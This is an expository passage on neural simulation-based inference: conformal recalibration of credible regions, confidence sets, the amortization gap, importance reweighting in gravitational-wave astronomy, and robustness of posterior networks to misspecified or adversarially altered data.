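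With only 2,000 simulations in total, the tree did about as well as a single threshold, while the transformed score was among the best on nine problems. At 10,000 simulations, each cell needed at least 300 calibration pairs, so 2,000 pairs allowed at most six cells. Six cells divide high-dimensional data coarsely, and coverage can still vary considerably within each one.

Recalibration sometimes shrank the regions. With 10,000 simulations, the tree made them 22% larger on a mixture of two normal distributions, where plain NPE was overconfident, but 26% smaller on Two Moons, where plain NPE was too conservative.

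For most problems in the benchmark, exact posterior samples were available for only ten observations, so the local results for those problems depend on a few cases. The experiments also used the same calibration pairs to build the tree and to set the thresholds, which gives each cell more data but voids the exact guarantee. According to the paper, this had little effect on expected coverage. Using separate pairs for the two steps would preserve the guarantee.

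### Why exact coverage for every observation is out of reach

No method can guarantee 95% local coverage for every observation without making assumptions or giving useless regions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) states the known result that if a method has this guarantee for every possible distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every observation that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

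A continuous observation almost never appears in the calibration set. The set may contain many similar observations, but unless we assume the posterior varies smoothly, it could be completely different at the exact observation of interest. A region that keeps its coverage in every such case has to include nearly the whole parameter space.

A weaker guarantee might apply to every group that makes up at least a tenth of all observations. A simple way to achieve this is to use regions with 99.5% expected coverage. They miss at most 0.5% of the time overall, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the observations, the miss rate there would be at most 5%. In the Gaussian example, this makes the exact posterior's intervals 43% wider. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group of that size.

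Useful guarantees are possible if the researcher restricts the groups, for example to the cells of a regression tree or to small balls around chosen observations. Patel and colleagues calibrated separately within balls around five observations, using 100,000 pairs for each. This corrected local differences in coverage that remained with a single threshold.

Assuming that the posterior changes smoothly with the data also helps, because similar observations then carry information about each other. Many simulators plausibly satisfy this assumption, but it gives correct local coverage only as the calibration set grows. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for inferring a conditional mean or median, which here would be the posterior mean or median. A researcher who cares about one observation should therefore still run a local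 test after recalibrating.

### Confidence sets that hold for every parameter value

Conformal regions have the right coverage on average over the prior, which may not be enough for an astronomer who doubts that the prior describes the stars under study. A 95% confidence set contains the true parameter at least 95% of the time whatever its value:

P(θ ∈ C(x) | θ) ≥ 0.95 for every θ

Here θ is fixed and x varies, whereas local coverage fixes x and lets θ vary. Some papers on confidence sets also use the term "local coverage," so the two are easy to confuse. In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior's 95% interval contains the parameter only 11% of the time if θ is 4, so it is not a confidence set.

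The classical construction, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1937, tests every possible parameter value and keeps those that the data do not reject. Traditionally, this took a separate batch of simulations at each value. Dalmasso, Izbicki and Lee (2020), in *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting*, save most of these simulations by learning how the threshold varies with the parameter. With an NPE network, the procedure is:

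1. Simulate calibration pairs whose parameters cover the whole range of interest. They need not follow the prior.
2. Compute q(θ | x) for each pair.
3. Use quantile regression to learn c(θ), the value that q(θ | x) falls below in 5% of simulations at θ.
4. For a new observation x, report every θ for which q(θ | x) is greater than c(θ).

If θ is the true value, the density falls below c(θ) only 5% of the time, so the set contains θ 95% of the time. A poor approximation q makes the sets larger, but they still have 95% coverage as long as the thresholds are accurate.

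The density is only one possible choice in step 2. Dalmasso and colleagues used a classifier's estimate of the likelihood ratio, and *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (2021) develops the approach into a general framework. WALDO (Masserano and colleagues, 2023) starts from the predictions of any machine learning algorithm. *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) uses the full posterior density, which typically gives smaller sets than WALDO when the posterior is asymmetric or has several peaks. Its method can also learn the thresholds for all confidence levels at once.

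Carzon and colleagues illustrate it with the same prior and noise as the Gaussian example here. If θ and x are both 4, the exact 95% credible interval runs from 0.61 to 3.39 and misses θ because the prior pulls the interval toward zero. The 95% confidence set runs from 0.78 to 5.64 and contains θ. If x is 0, the set extends 1.64 to either side, compared with 1.96 for the textbook interval, which ignores the prior. The estimator that reports 0.5 gives the same sets as the exact posterior because its densities rank the observations in the same order at each θ.

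If the prior matches the population and q is exact, these sets have the smallest average size of any with the same coverage guarantee. A wrong prior makes them larger, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the regression estimates the thresholds, so it is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set. Carzon and colleagues used 50,000 calibration pairs for the one-parameter Gaussian example, far more than split conformal prediction needs. However, coverage at a given parameter value is easier to check than local coverage, because a researcher can run the simulator many times at the same θ but cannot make it produce the same continuous observation again. A classifier trained to predict from θ whether the region contains it can estimate coverage across the whole parameter range.

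In one of their applications, Carzon and colleagues inferred the energy and direction of gamma rays from the particle showers they cause in the atmosphere. They trained the network on simulated showers from a source like the Crab Nebula. The network's 90% credible regions had 86% coverage on showers from that source, 81% on showers from the galaxy Markarian 421, and 73% on showers from a hypothetical dark matter signal. The confidence sets had about 90% coverage for all three.

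In another, they trained a network mainly on giant stars. Its 90% regions almost never contained the true properties of stars like the Sun. Calibrating on stars of the missing kinds raised coverage to about 90% but made the regions larger. Conformal calibration on giants alone would not have revealed the problem.

Confidence sets are therefore the better choice when the population may differ from the prior, as in a survey of many objects. They do not give the probability of parameter values given a particular observation, so recalibrated credible regions are better for a researcher who trusts the prior and wants that probability. Both methods need calibration data from the same process as the real data, and their guarantees can fail if the simulator is wrong.

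### What remains wrong with the posterior

Recalibrating a region does not change the density q(θ | x), samples from the network, or any averages or predictions based on those samples. After recalibration, the Gaussian estimator with standard deviation 0.5 has a correct 95% interval but still assigns values more than 1.41 above the mean only a tenth of their exact probability. A health agency that used such a density to calculate the risk of a large outbreak could underestimate that risk just as badly.

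One can recalibrate at every credibility level and construct a new distribution from the results. In the Gaussian example, this would recover the exact posterior, because the estimator's error is the same for every observation. The approach is less reliable when the error varies between observations. One of the alternatives in the *CP4SBI* benchmark resamples the posterior this way, and its regions with the diffusion model did not reach the nominal expected coverage on any of the ten problems.

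Recalibration can also leave the estimated posterior mean wrong. The Gaussian estimator with mean x/4 and standard deviation 0.79 already has correct expected coverage at every level, so adjusting its levels changes nothing. When x is 3, its mean is 0.75 instead of 1.5, and its 95% interval has 87% local coverage.

A threshold that gives correct coverage for all parameters jointly may not do so for a single parameter. A researcher who reports an interval for one parameter therefore has to compute and calibrate scores for that parameter separately, but can reuse the same calibration pairs.

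Recalibration cannot supply information that the network failed to learn. Suppose an estimator in the Gaussian example always returns the prior, and a researcher calibrates it on observations close to x = 3. The resulting interval, from −2.66 to 2.66, has 95% local coverage, but it is almost twice as long as the exact posterior's interval because it is still centered on zero.

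## Measuring the amortization gap and correcting a single posterior

Recalibration adjusts the regions a researcher reports but leaves the posterior unchanged. Someone who needs an accurate posterior for one observation can often get it by doing more computation for that observation alone. How much this helps depends on where the error comes from.

### Splitting the error in two

An NPE network picks each posterior from a fixed family of distributions, such as all normal distributions or everything that a particular flow can represent. For an observation x, let p be the exact posterior, q the network's posterior and q* the member of the family closest to p. The error of q splits into two parts:

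KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p ‖ q*) + [KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p ‖ q*)]

The first part is the approximation gap, which would remain even if the researcher fitted the family to x separately. The part in brackets is the amortization gap. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) defines it for NPE as the expected loss at the observed data minus the lowest loss that the family allows there. This definition includes errors from too few simulations or incomplete training as well as error from sharing one network.

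In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior is normal, so a network that outputs normal distributions has no approximation gap. The estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 has an error of 0.153, all of it amortization gap. If the exact posterior instead has two equal peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the closest normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.06. Its error of 0.72 is all approximation gap, so reducing it requires a more flexible family of distributions rather than better training.

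An estimator can have an amortization gap without being overconfident, because the gap measures the size of the error but not its direction. The Gaussian estimator that reports a standard deviation of 1 has a gap of 0.097 and is conservative. The one with mean x/4 and standard deviation 0.79 has a gap of 0.11 and exactly correct expected coverage.

### How large the gap is in image models

The terms come from Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The generator turns a short vector of hidden variables z into a probability distribution over images. The encoder does the reverse, taking an image x and returning an approximate posterior over z, so it is an amortized estimator. The two networks train together on real images by maximizing the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

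ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q ‖ p)

Cremer and colleagues kept each trained generator fixed and fitted a separate posterior to each image. For the simplest family, independent normal distributions, they started the mean and variance at the prior's values and adjusted them by gradient steps until the ELBO stopped improving. The amortization gap is this final ELBO minus the ELBO from the encoder's posterior. To get the approximation gap, they estimated log p(x) with two sampling methods and took the higher estimate. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (color photographs).

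The table gives the gaps in nats, the unit of a KL divergence with natural logarithms. The larger encoder had 500 units per hidden layer instead of 200.

| Images | Family of posteriors | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap with larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Independent normals | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| MNIST | Flow-based | 1.44 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Independent normals | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
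| Fashion-MNIST | Flow-based | 1.69 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Independent normals | 14.75 | 37.47 | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow-based | 1.60 | 42.12 | Not tested |

The approximation and amortization gaps were about equal on the digits, but on the photographs most of the error came from the amortization gap, which is caused by sharing one encoder. A flow nearly eliminated the approximation gap on the photographs and left an amortization gap of 42 nats. The larger encoder reduced the amortization gap in all four cases tested.

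A flow can also reduce the amortization gap. When Cremer and colleagues replaced the encoder of a trained MNIST model with a single linear layer, the gap was 43 nats with independent normals and 13 nats with a flow. The flow's extra parameters partly made up for the weak encoder.

### Larger encoders, smaller ones and encoders that adapt

All these gaps are for training images, and a larger encoder can do worse on new ones. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder overfitted on Fashion-MNIST. On held-out images, the model with this encoder had a clearly lower ELBO than one with a flow, although the two models assigned the images similar probabilities.

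Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, go further and argue for deliberately limiting the encoder. One of their methods adds random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces it to give similar images similar posteriors. Another caps the size of the encoder's weights. On three small datasets, partial use of noise reduced the total gap on held-out images from 8.5 to 6.3 nats for MNIST and from 28.9 to 23.4 for silhouettes of objects. The gap rose slightly, from 12.0 to 12.6, for OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters. The probability of the held-out images improved on all three datasets.

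The two findings are compatible because more capacity helps on the training data but can hurt on new data. Researchers using NPE can choose how much capacity to use by comparing training and held-out loss. Part of the benefit that Shu and colleagues report does not apply to NPE, because it comes from limiting the encoder to keep the generator from overfitting, and NPE has a fixed simulator instead of a trained generator.

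A third option is to let the network's weights vary with the observation. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) add a second network that takes the image and outputs a correction to the encoder's weights. Inference still takes a single pass, whereas earlier methods refined each posterior with extra gradient steps. Because the second network can output zero, the best ELBO the combined system can reach is at least as high as the original encoder's. This guarantee doesn't rule out overfitting, but in their experiments the held-out ELBO improved consistently on standard image benchmarks, and the amortization gap shrank on synthetic data with known posteriors.

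### Why these numbers do not transfer to NPE

Variational autoencoders minimize KL(q ‖ p), the reverse divergence, which averages over the approximation. NPE minimizes the forward divergence KL(p ‖ q), which averages over the exact posterior. The two rank the Gaussian estimators in opposite orders:

| Reported standard deviation | Forward divergence (NPE) | Reverse divergence (ELBO) |
|---|---|---|
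| 0.5 (too narrow) | 0.153 | 0.097 |
| 0.707 (exact) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (too wide) | 0.097 | 0.153 |

The difference is larger when the family cannot fit the posterior. For the posterior with peaks at −2 and 2, the normal distribution with the smallest reverse divergence covers one peak and misses the other. Its 95% interval contains only about 48% of the exact posterior's mass, while the 95% interval of the best forward fit contains nearly all of it. An approximation gap therefore tends to make a variational autoencoder's posteriors overconfident and NPE's posteriors too wide.

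Cremer and colleagues found that the generator learns to produce posteriors that suit the encoder's family, which keeps the approximation gap small. A scientific simulator does not adapt to the encoder, so NPE with a simple family may have a much larger approximation gap than these models. The image experiments show that sharing a network can be the main source of error, but they don't measure that error in NPE or show whether it narrows the posterior.

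### Reweighting samples when the likelihood is available

Some simulators have a likelihood that a researcher can compute, even if doing so takes a lot of time. The network's samples then need only a correction for having come from q instead of the exact posterior. This is importance weighting:

1. Draw n parameters θᵢ from q(θ | x).
2. Give each the weight wᵢ = p(x | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | x).
3. Use the weighted samples for every interval, mean or probability.

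The unknown evidence p(x) is not needed, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. In fact, the average weight is an estimate of the evidence, which researchers use to compare models. If q is exact, all the weights are equal. Otherwise, the weighted samples are worth fewer independent ones, about

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The ratio n_eff/n is the sampling efficiency. Reweighting corrects both gaps. For example, *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) uses reweighting to refine the output of a network that can return only normal distributions.

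The correction works much better for a posterior that is too wide than for one that is too narrow. In the Gaussian example, the estimator that reports a standard deviation of 1 has an efficiency of 87%, so 1,000 of its samples are worth about 870 exact ones. For the estimator that reports 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite. A sample at distance δ from the mean has a weight proportional to exp(δ²), and the rare samples far from the mean have such large weights that the average squared weight never converges. With normal distributions, this happens whenever the reported variance is at most half the exact variance. Here the reported variance is 0.25 and the exact variance is 0.5.

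The measured efficiency may not reveal the problem. With samples from the narrow estimator, it is typically about two-thirds for 1,000 samples and still about one half for a million. But 5% of the exact posterior lies more than 1.39 from the mean, where only five or six of the 1,000 samples fall, so the ends of the corrected 95% interval depend on those few samples. It is a good idea to repeat the calculation with more samples and check whether the efficiency keeps falling. Sampling from a deliberately widened posterior is even safer, and the weights are still valid, as they are for any distribution whose density the researcher can compute.

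A missing peak is worse because the efficiency can stay high. If q covers only one of two equal peaks and fits that peak well, the weights are almost equal and the efficiency is close to 100%, although half of the posterior is missing. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* that NPE is well suited to reweighting because the forward divergence is infinite if q is zero anywhere the exact posterior is not. This is an advantage over training with the ELBO, but q can still miss a peak. A density of one in a billion is nonzero but in practice produces no samples, and an overfitted network may assign densities that low to plausible parameters.

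### Gravitational-wave inference

The main practical use of this correction is in gravitational-wave astronomy. Astronomers infer about 15 parameters of a black hole merger, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky, from a faint signal in noisy detector data. They can compute the likelihood because they model the noise as Gaussian, but each evaluation requires simulating the waveform. Standard methods need many evaluations, mostly one after another, so the main reason to use NPE here is speed.

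Dax and colleagues reweighted the output of DINGO, an NPE network built on a normalizing flow, for 42 black-hole mergers, drawing 100,000 samples per merger with each of two waveform models. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower, more detailed one. An efficiency of 10.9% still leaves the equivalent of about 10,900 independent samples, and it is respectable for so many parameters. If 15 independent parameters each had a posterior too wide by the same factor as the Gaussian estimator that reports 1, the efficiency would be 0.87 to the 15th power, or about 12%.

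With one GPU and 64 processor cores, an analysis typically took less than an hour with the faster model and about ten hours with the slower one, for which a standard sampler would need several months. For one merger, GW151012, reweighting brought the posterior closer to that from a long MCMC run. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence across parameters, a measure of the difference between two distributions, fell from 0.0090 to 0.0007 nats, and the largest fell from 0.053 to 0.0022. Astronomers treat two posteriors as indistinguishable if no parameter's divergence exceeds 0.002 nats, so the largest was still just above the limit.

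The network often failed to learn the phase of the wave and returned the prior for it. This did little harm to the other parameters but greatly reduced the efficiency, since few samples had a phase consistent with their other parameters. Dax and colleagues therefore left the phase out of the network and sampled it by evaluating the likelihood on a grid of 5,001 values.

Low efficiency also identified cases where the network had failed. Efficiency was below 1% for four mergers with the faster model and eight with the slower one, and several of these had known data-quality problems. It was about 0.001% for a recording with a burst of detector noise but no signal. Low efficiency is a reliable reason to distrust the uncorrected posterior, but the posterior can still be missing a peak when efficiency is high.

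Later studies report a wide range of efficiencies. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) analyzed 38 mergers with a different network and got a median efficiency of 7%. Efficiency was above 1% for 29 of the mergers, and each of those took between three minutes and an hour and a half to analyze. The other nine took up to 35 hours. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024) extends the method to neutron stars, whose signals are much longer. Its network infers all 17 parameters in one second, and reweighting can then refine the result.

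Strong signals are the hardest case because they make the exact posterior narrow, which leaves less room for error. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested DINGO on simulated data for LISA, a planned space-based detector. At signal-to-noise ratios of about 87, 500 and 1,000, the efficiency was 50%, 12% and 0.05%, respectively. In the last case, the effective sample size was 10, which is too small for any credible interval.

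Su, Yang and Wang (2026) give the most detailed account of how much computation reweighting takes, in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*. They added six parameters that measure departures from general relativity and compared reweighted NPE with nested sampling, a standard method that moves a population of points toward higher likelihood.

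| | GW150914, reweighted NPE | GW150914, nested sampling | GW250114, reweighted NPE | GW250114, nested sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling efficiency | 1.21% | – | 0.041% | – |
| Samples or effective samples | 4,231 | 5,371 | 1,037 | 6,153 |
| Elapsed time | 38 minutes | 177 hours | 4.4 hours | 238 hours |
| Reported processor time | 74 hours | 499 hours | 521 hours | 1,485 hours |

Elapsed time fell by a factor of more than 50 for both mergers, largely because independent samples can run on many processor cores at once. The saving in computation is smaller, and for GW250114, whose signal is about three times as strong as the other's, the neural method used about twice as much processor time per effective sample as nested sampling. Neither comparison includes training, for which Su and colleagues simulated three million signals per merger.

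NPE with reweighting is now an established research tool in gravitational-wave astronomy and often appears alongside nested sampling, but it has not replaced nested sampling as the standard method. Gupte, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters as the origin*, used both DINGO networks and nested sampling to look for elongated orbits in 84 mergers from a recent observing run. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations used nested sampling to estimate the parameters for that run's official catalog, *GWTC-4.0* (2025).

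### Adding MCMC when reweighting fails

If the efficiency is too low, a researcher who can compute the likelihood can run MCMC starting from the network's samples. The chains begin in or near the right region, which saves much of the usual warm-up. In the long run, they sample the exact posterior however poor the network is, but a finite run can still miss a peak that the network missed.

The network can also propose the moves of a Markov chain. The chain draws a new parameter from q and accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the new weight to the current one, capped at 1. It moves slowly if q is narrow. In the Gaussian example with a reported standard deviation of 0.5, a chain that reaches a value 2 away from the mean stays there for about 40 steps on average, because almost every proposal has a much smaller weight.

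*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) combines these steps for projects with many datasets. The network first produces a posterior for every dataset. Diagnostics then identify which datasets need importance weighting, and which of those need MCMC. This keeps the average computation per dataset low if the network is accurate for most of them.

### Training again near the observation

Weights and acceptance probabilities both require the likelihood. Without it, a researcher can reduce the amortization gap by training on simulations that resemble the observation. Kelly and colleagues give each simulated pair a weight w(x) that is large when its data are close to the observed data. This leaves the target posterior unchanged, because

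w(x) p(θ, x) / ∫ w(x) p(θ′, x) dθ′ = p(θ | x)

The weight cancels if it depends only on the data, so selecting by data avoids both the correction that sequential NPE needs and that method's risk of reinforcing an early mistake.

Suppose the observation in the Gaussian example is x = 2, and the researcher keeps only simulations with x between 1.5 and 2.5. About 108 of 1,024 qualify. With unlimited simulations from this range, a single normal distribution fitted to the parameters would have mean 0.96 and standard deviation 0.72, close to the exact 1 and 0.707. This method needs no network because the posterior hardly changes within the range. But for an observation of 4, a range of the same width would contain only about six simulations.

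Kelly and colleagues prove an upper bound on the amortization gap that, for narrow ranges, shrinks in proportion to the width of the range. The bound contains unknown constants, and it leaves out overfitting because it assumes unlimited simulations within the range. They choose the weights either with random forests, which group simulations with similar data, or with a short run of ABC. Both can remove extreme simulations that would otherwise dominate training. They cite a detailed neuron model in which 99.98% of prior draws produced data with undefined features. Their experiments combine local training with a method for handling errors in the simulator, so they do not show how much local training achieves by itself.

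Li and Tang suggest keeping the part of the network that summarizes the data and replacing the part that turns those summaries into a posterior. Good summaries may be easier to learn than an accurate posterior, because the same ones often work for every dataset. To replace the network's posterior, the researcher can run MCMC with an ABC comparison of simulated and observed summaries at each step. If the summaries are poor near the observation, the researcher can retrain them on simulations similar to it.

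### A chain built from neural updates

Models with thousands of parameters are too large for one network to learn the whole posterior accurately. Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, train networks for small blocks of parameters instead. In a study of many people, for example, one network might infer a person's parameters from that person's data and the current estimates for the population. In each sweep, a Markov chain draws new values for every person in turn from the network, then updates the population parameters by ordinary MCMC. The method uses the same network for every person and never computes the likelihood of a person's data.

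The chain would converge to the exact joint posterior if the network's posteriors for the blocks were exact. No step checks the network's draws, so if they are wrong, the chain converges to a different distribution. Stevenson and colleagues state that longer chains do not eliminate these errors. The Gaussian example has only one block, so every sweep would be a new draw from the network, and the standard deviation would still be 0.5 after a million sweeps.

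Errors also spread to parameters that the chain updates exactly. Suppose the exact posterior is normal, with two parameters that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The chain draws the first parameter from the network's conditional distribution, whose standard deviation is 29% too small, and the second from its exact conditional distribution. The chain then converges to a distribution whose standard deviations are 15% too small for the first parameter and 12% too small for the second.

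Stevenson and colleagues prove that, for a chain that starts from the exact posterior, no probability can be wrong by more than √(tD/2) after t sweeps. Here D is the KL divergence of the network's posteriors from the exact ones, averaged over the exact joint posterior and summed over blocks. If D is 0.001, the bound is 0.22 after 100 sweeps and reaches 1 after 2,000, at which point it no longer limits the error.

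They also prove that a small D does not guarantee a good result in the long run. Their proof uses two unknowns, A and B, each either 0 or 1. In one version, A is 1 with probability 2% under the exact posterior. When A is 1, B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the network gives B = 1 a probability of 99.99%. This error affects only a rare case, so D is just 0.077, half the divergence of the Gaussian estimator that reports 0.5. However, B = 1 makes A = 1 almost certain, so the chain seldom leaves that state and ends up with A = 1 about 98% of the time.

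The experiments did not show such extreme failures. The first fitted a model with 21,757 parameters to the test scores of 256,416 students. A classifier was trained to distinguish the method's samples from those of an exact sampler, with a score of 0.5 meaning the two were indistinguishable. It scored 0.508 on the overall parameters but 0.764 on all the parameters together. In the second experiment, which modeled bicycle rentals at 200 stations, the scores were 0.62 and 1.0, probably because of a small, consistent bias in one type of parameter. The overall parameters may therefore be usable even when the joint posterior is clearly wrong.

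The neural method saves time only when exact updates are slow. On the test scores, the exact sampler was 10.4 times faster than the neural method, but on the bicycle data, the neural method was more than three times as efficient as a standard MCMC sampler for the larger sets of stations.

The third experiment used a model of decision-making that has no computable likelihood. In 100 simulated studies of 500 people, the method estimated the population parameters more accurately than two fully amortized methods that used nearly the same number of simulations. One of those had a low calibration error mainly because its posteriors stayed close to the prior. Stevenson and colleagues then applied the trained network, without retraining, to real data from 5,015 people, which took about 11 minutes. For this model, no exact posterior was available for comparison.

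### What each correction costs

| Method | Needs the likelihood? | Main cost for each observation | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Yes | One likelihood evaluation per sample, and more samples if efficiency is low | Parameter values that the network almost never samples |
| MCMC started from the network | Yes | Many likelihood evaluations in sequence | Peaks that the chains do not reach |
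| Training near the observation | No | New training and usually more simulations | Errors of the new network |
| MCMC with ABC on learned summaries | No | At least one simulation per step | Loose matching and information missing from the summaries |
| Semi-amortized chain | Not for the blocks that the network updates | A new chain, with checks for convergence | Errors of the network in each block |

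If the likelihood is available and takes little time to compute, there is hardly any reason to publish a network's posterior without reweighting it. In problems like the Seattle influenza outbreak, where nobody can compute the likelihood, none of these methods recovers the exact posterior in practice. If a second network learns the likelihood, the weights correct the first network's errors only to the extent that the second is accurate. The computation can also take prohibitively long. With the stellar stream simulator, 10,000 steps of MCMC with ABC would take one processor core at least 108 hours.

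A locally retrained posterior also needs a new coverage test, since the original network's test no longer applies. The researcher simulates test observations close to the real one and, as with a sequential method, has to repeat the whole correction for each.

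## When real data differ from the simulations

The coverage tests described so far use pairs drawn from the prior and simulator, and conformal guarantees hold only for data from the same source as the calibration pairs. Real data come from a different process, which the simulator approximates with varying accuracy. Statisticians call a mismatch between the simulator and this process misspecification, and tests on simulated pairs cannot detect it.

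### An error in the model and an error in the network

Suppose the real noise in the Gaussian example has a standard deviation of 2, while the simulator assumes 1. The simulator's exact posterior still has mean x/2 and a 95% interval that extends 1.39 to either side. But the true parameter varies around x/2 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so the interval contains it only 78% of the time. A coverage test on simulated pairs would still show 95% coverage.

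This error comes from the model, so more simulations would not reduce it. An inaccurate network lowers coverage further. The estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 has 83% coverage on simulated data and 62% on the real data. Conformal calibration on simulated pairs would widen its interval to ±1.39 but raise coverage on the real data only to 78%.

Misspecification can also make the network less accurate, because real observations may be unlike anything in its training data. In this example, about 7% of real observations lie more than 4 from zero, compared with 0.5% of simulated ones. The simulator's exact posterior is still well defined there, but the network has to extrapolate. Kelly and colleagues note that extrapolation often produces overconfident posteriors. This adds to the loss of coverage that misspecification causes even for exact credible regions.

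The two errors need different remedies. Bringing the network closer to the simulator's exact posterior can raise coverage to at most 78% here.

### How networks fail on altered data

Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, measured the network's error separately from the simulator's. They chose simulators whose exact posteriors they could sample, altered the simulated observations, and measured how much of the exact posterior for each altered observation fell inside the network's credible region. The exact posterior itself scores 95% at the 95% level, however wrong the simulator is.

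They took 50 observations from each of three simulators and applied four increasing levels of misspecification:

- In a normal model with an unknown mean and 100 data points, they added random noise to every point.
- In a model of financial volatility, they multiplied 16 consecutive values out of 100 by five, and by more at higher levels, to imitate a market shock in February 2018.
- In SLCP, they added random noise to each of the four data points.

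The networks used NPE, NRE or neural likelihood estimation (NLE), which learns the likelihood and then runs MCMC. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 simulations. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple form of ABC that kept the closest 1,000 of 100,000 simulations.

The normal model shows how a network can go wrong. In one version, the network receives only the mean and standard deviation of the 100 points. The simulator's noise always has a standard deviation of 1, so the sample standard deviation stays close to 1 during training and carries no information about the unknown mean. Extra noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the sample standard deviation to about 2.24. The exact posterior does not depend on this value, but the networks' posteriors did, and NPE and NLE put their probability in ranges that did not overlap. The error also changed unpredictably between training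 runs, so a researcher could not correct it by estimating a fixed bias.

The posteriors generally became less conservative and more variable as misspecification grew. For the normal model with these two summaries, Cannon and colleagues label NPE's results unusable at three misspecification levels with 1,000 training simulations, at one level with 10,000 and at none with 100,000. More simulations helped, but coverage still tended to fall at higher levels. On the volatility model, no method gave satisfactory results at every level.

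They tried two remedies, ensembles and sharpness-aware minimization. Ensembles helped in most settings, but an ensemble was sometimes less conservative than its average member. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for network weights at which the loss stays low if the weights change slightly. It helped NPE substantially on the normal model with summaries, but made NRE and NLE somewhat worse there at high levels of misspecification. On SLCP it helped NRE and NLE but not NPE. No approach they tested prevented failure in every case.

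ABC stayed conservative on the normal model and became only slightly overconfident on SLCP at the highest level. This is probably because it doesn't extrapolate and can only return parameters from simulations it has run. Even so, it was not conservative on the volatility model.

Some of the alterations were extreme. By the paper's formula, the first level for SLCP adds noise with a standard deviation of at least 100, while the simulator's own noise has a standard deviation of at most 9. The study is good evidence that networks can fail badly on unfamiliar data, but it does not show how often they fail when a simulator is only slightly wrong.

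### Small changes that do the most damage

Small changes can also cause large errors if someone chooses them for that purpose. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, searched for the change δ to an observation that most alters the network's posterior:

maximize KL(q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ)), with the size of δ at most ε

In one study, researchers trained NPE on 100,000 simulations for each of six problems, then made adversarial changes to 10,000 held-out observations per problem. On every problem except a linear Gaussian one, these changes moved the posterior several orders of magnitude more than random changes of the same size. With larger adversarial changes, the posteriors became overconfident around the wrong parameters. Simulations from these posteriors resembled neither the original observation nor the altered one.

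The damaging changes differed greatly between networks trained for the same simulator, so they worked mostly because of flaws in individual networks. A few also produced data that the simulator could not generate. In an epidemic model, for example, one change made infections rise again after they had nearly reached zero.

The study describes a worst case, since real measurement errors are rarely this harmful. But it shows that good coverage on simulated data is no evidence that the posterior changes smoothly with the data.

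The defense proposed by Gloeckler and colleagues penalizes posteriors that react strongly to small changes. For a small δ, the divergence above is approximately

½ δᵀ I δ

where I is the Fisher information matrix, the average of the products of the slopes of log q with respect to the data. Finding the worst δ at every training step would take too much computing, so they penalize the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries instead. This sum is the average squared slope, and it is at least as large as the squared slope in the worst direction.

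Like the slope penalty in robust NPE, this penalty changes the best solution even with unlimited simulations. In the Gaussian example, with penalty strength λ, the best normal posterior is exactly the posterior for a simulator with noise variance 1 + 2λ. At a strength of 1.5, the network would therefore give the correct posterior if the real noise had a standard deviation of 2. This suggests why the defense can also help with ordinary misspecification, but a researcher who doesn't know the real noise has no way to choose the right strength.

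The penalty made the posteriors more conservative on all six problems, and they often still covered the true parameters after medium or large changes to the data. Intermediate penalty strengths made the posteriors much more robust and only slightly less accurate on unaltered data. Ensembles and training with added noise barely helped. The penalty also worked on a 31-parameter model of a crab's nerve circuit, where ordinary NPE was overconfident on altered data and the penalized version was underconfident. Training took about four times as long as ordinary NPE.

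### Checking whether an observation resembles the simulations

Before using any remedy, a researcher can check whether the simulator produces data like the real observation. Deistler and colleagues recommend first comparing the observation's summaries with histograms of the simulated ones. For a more thorough check, the researcher can train a density model on the simulated data alone and see whether the real observation has an exceptionally low density under it. Neither check needs a posterior network. With high-dimensional data, the researcher can check whether the real observation has unusual values for the features the posterior network has learned.

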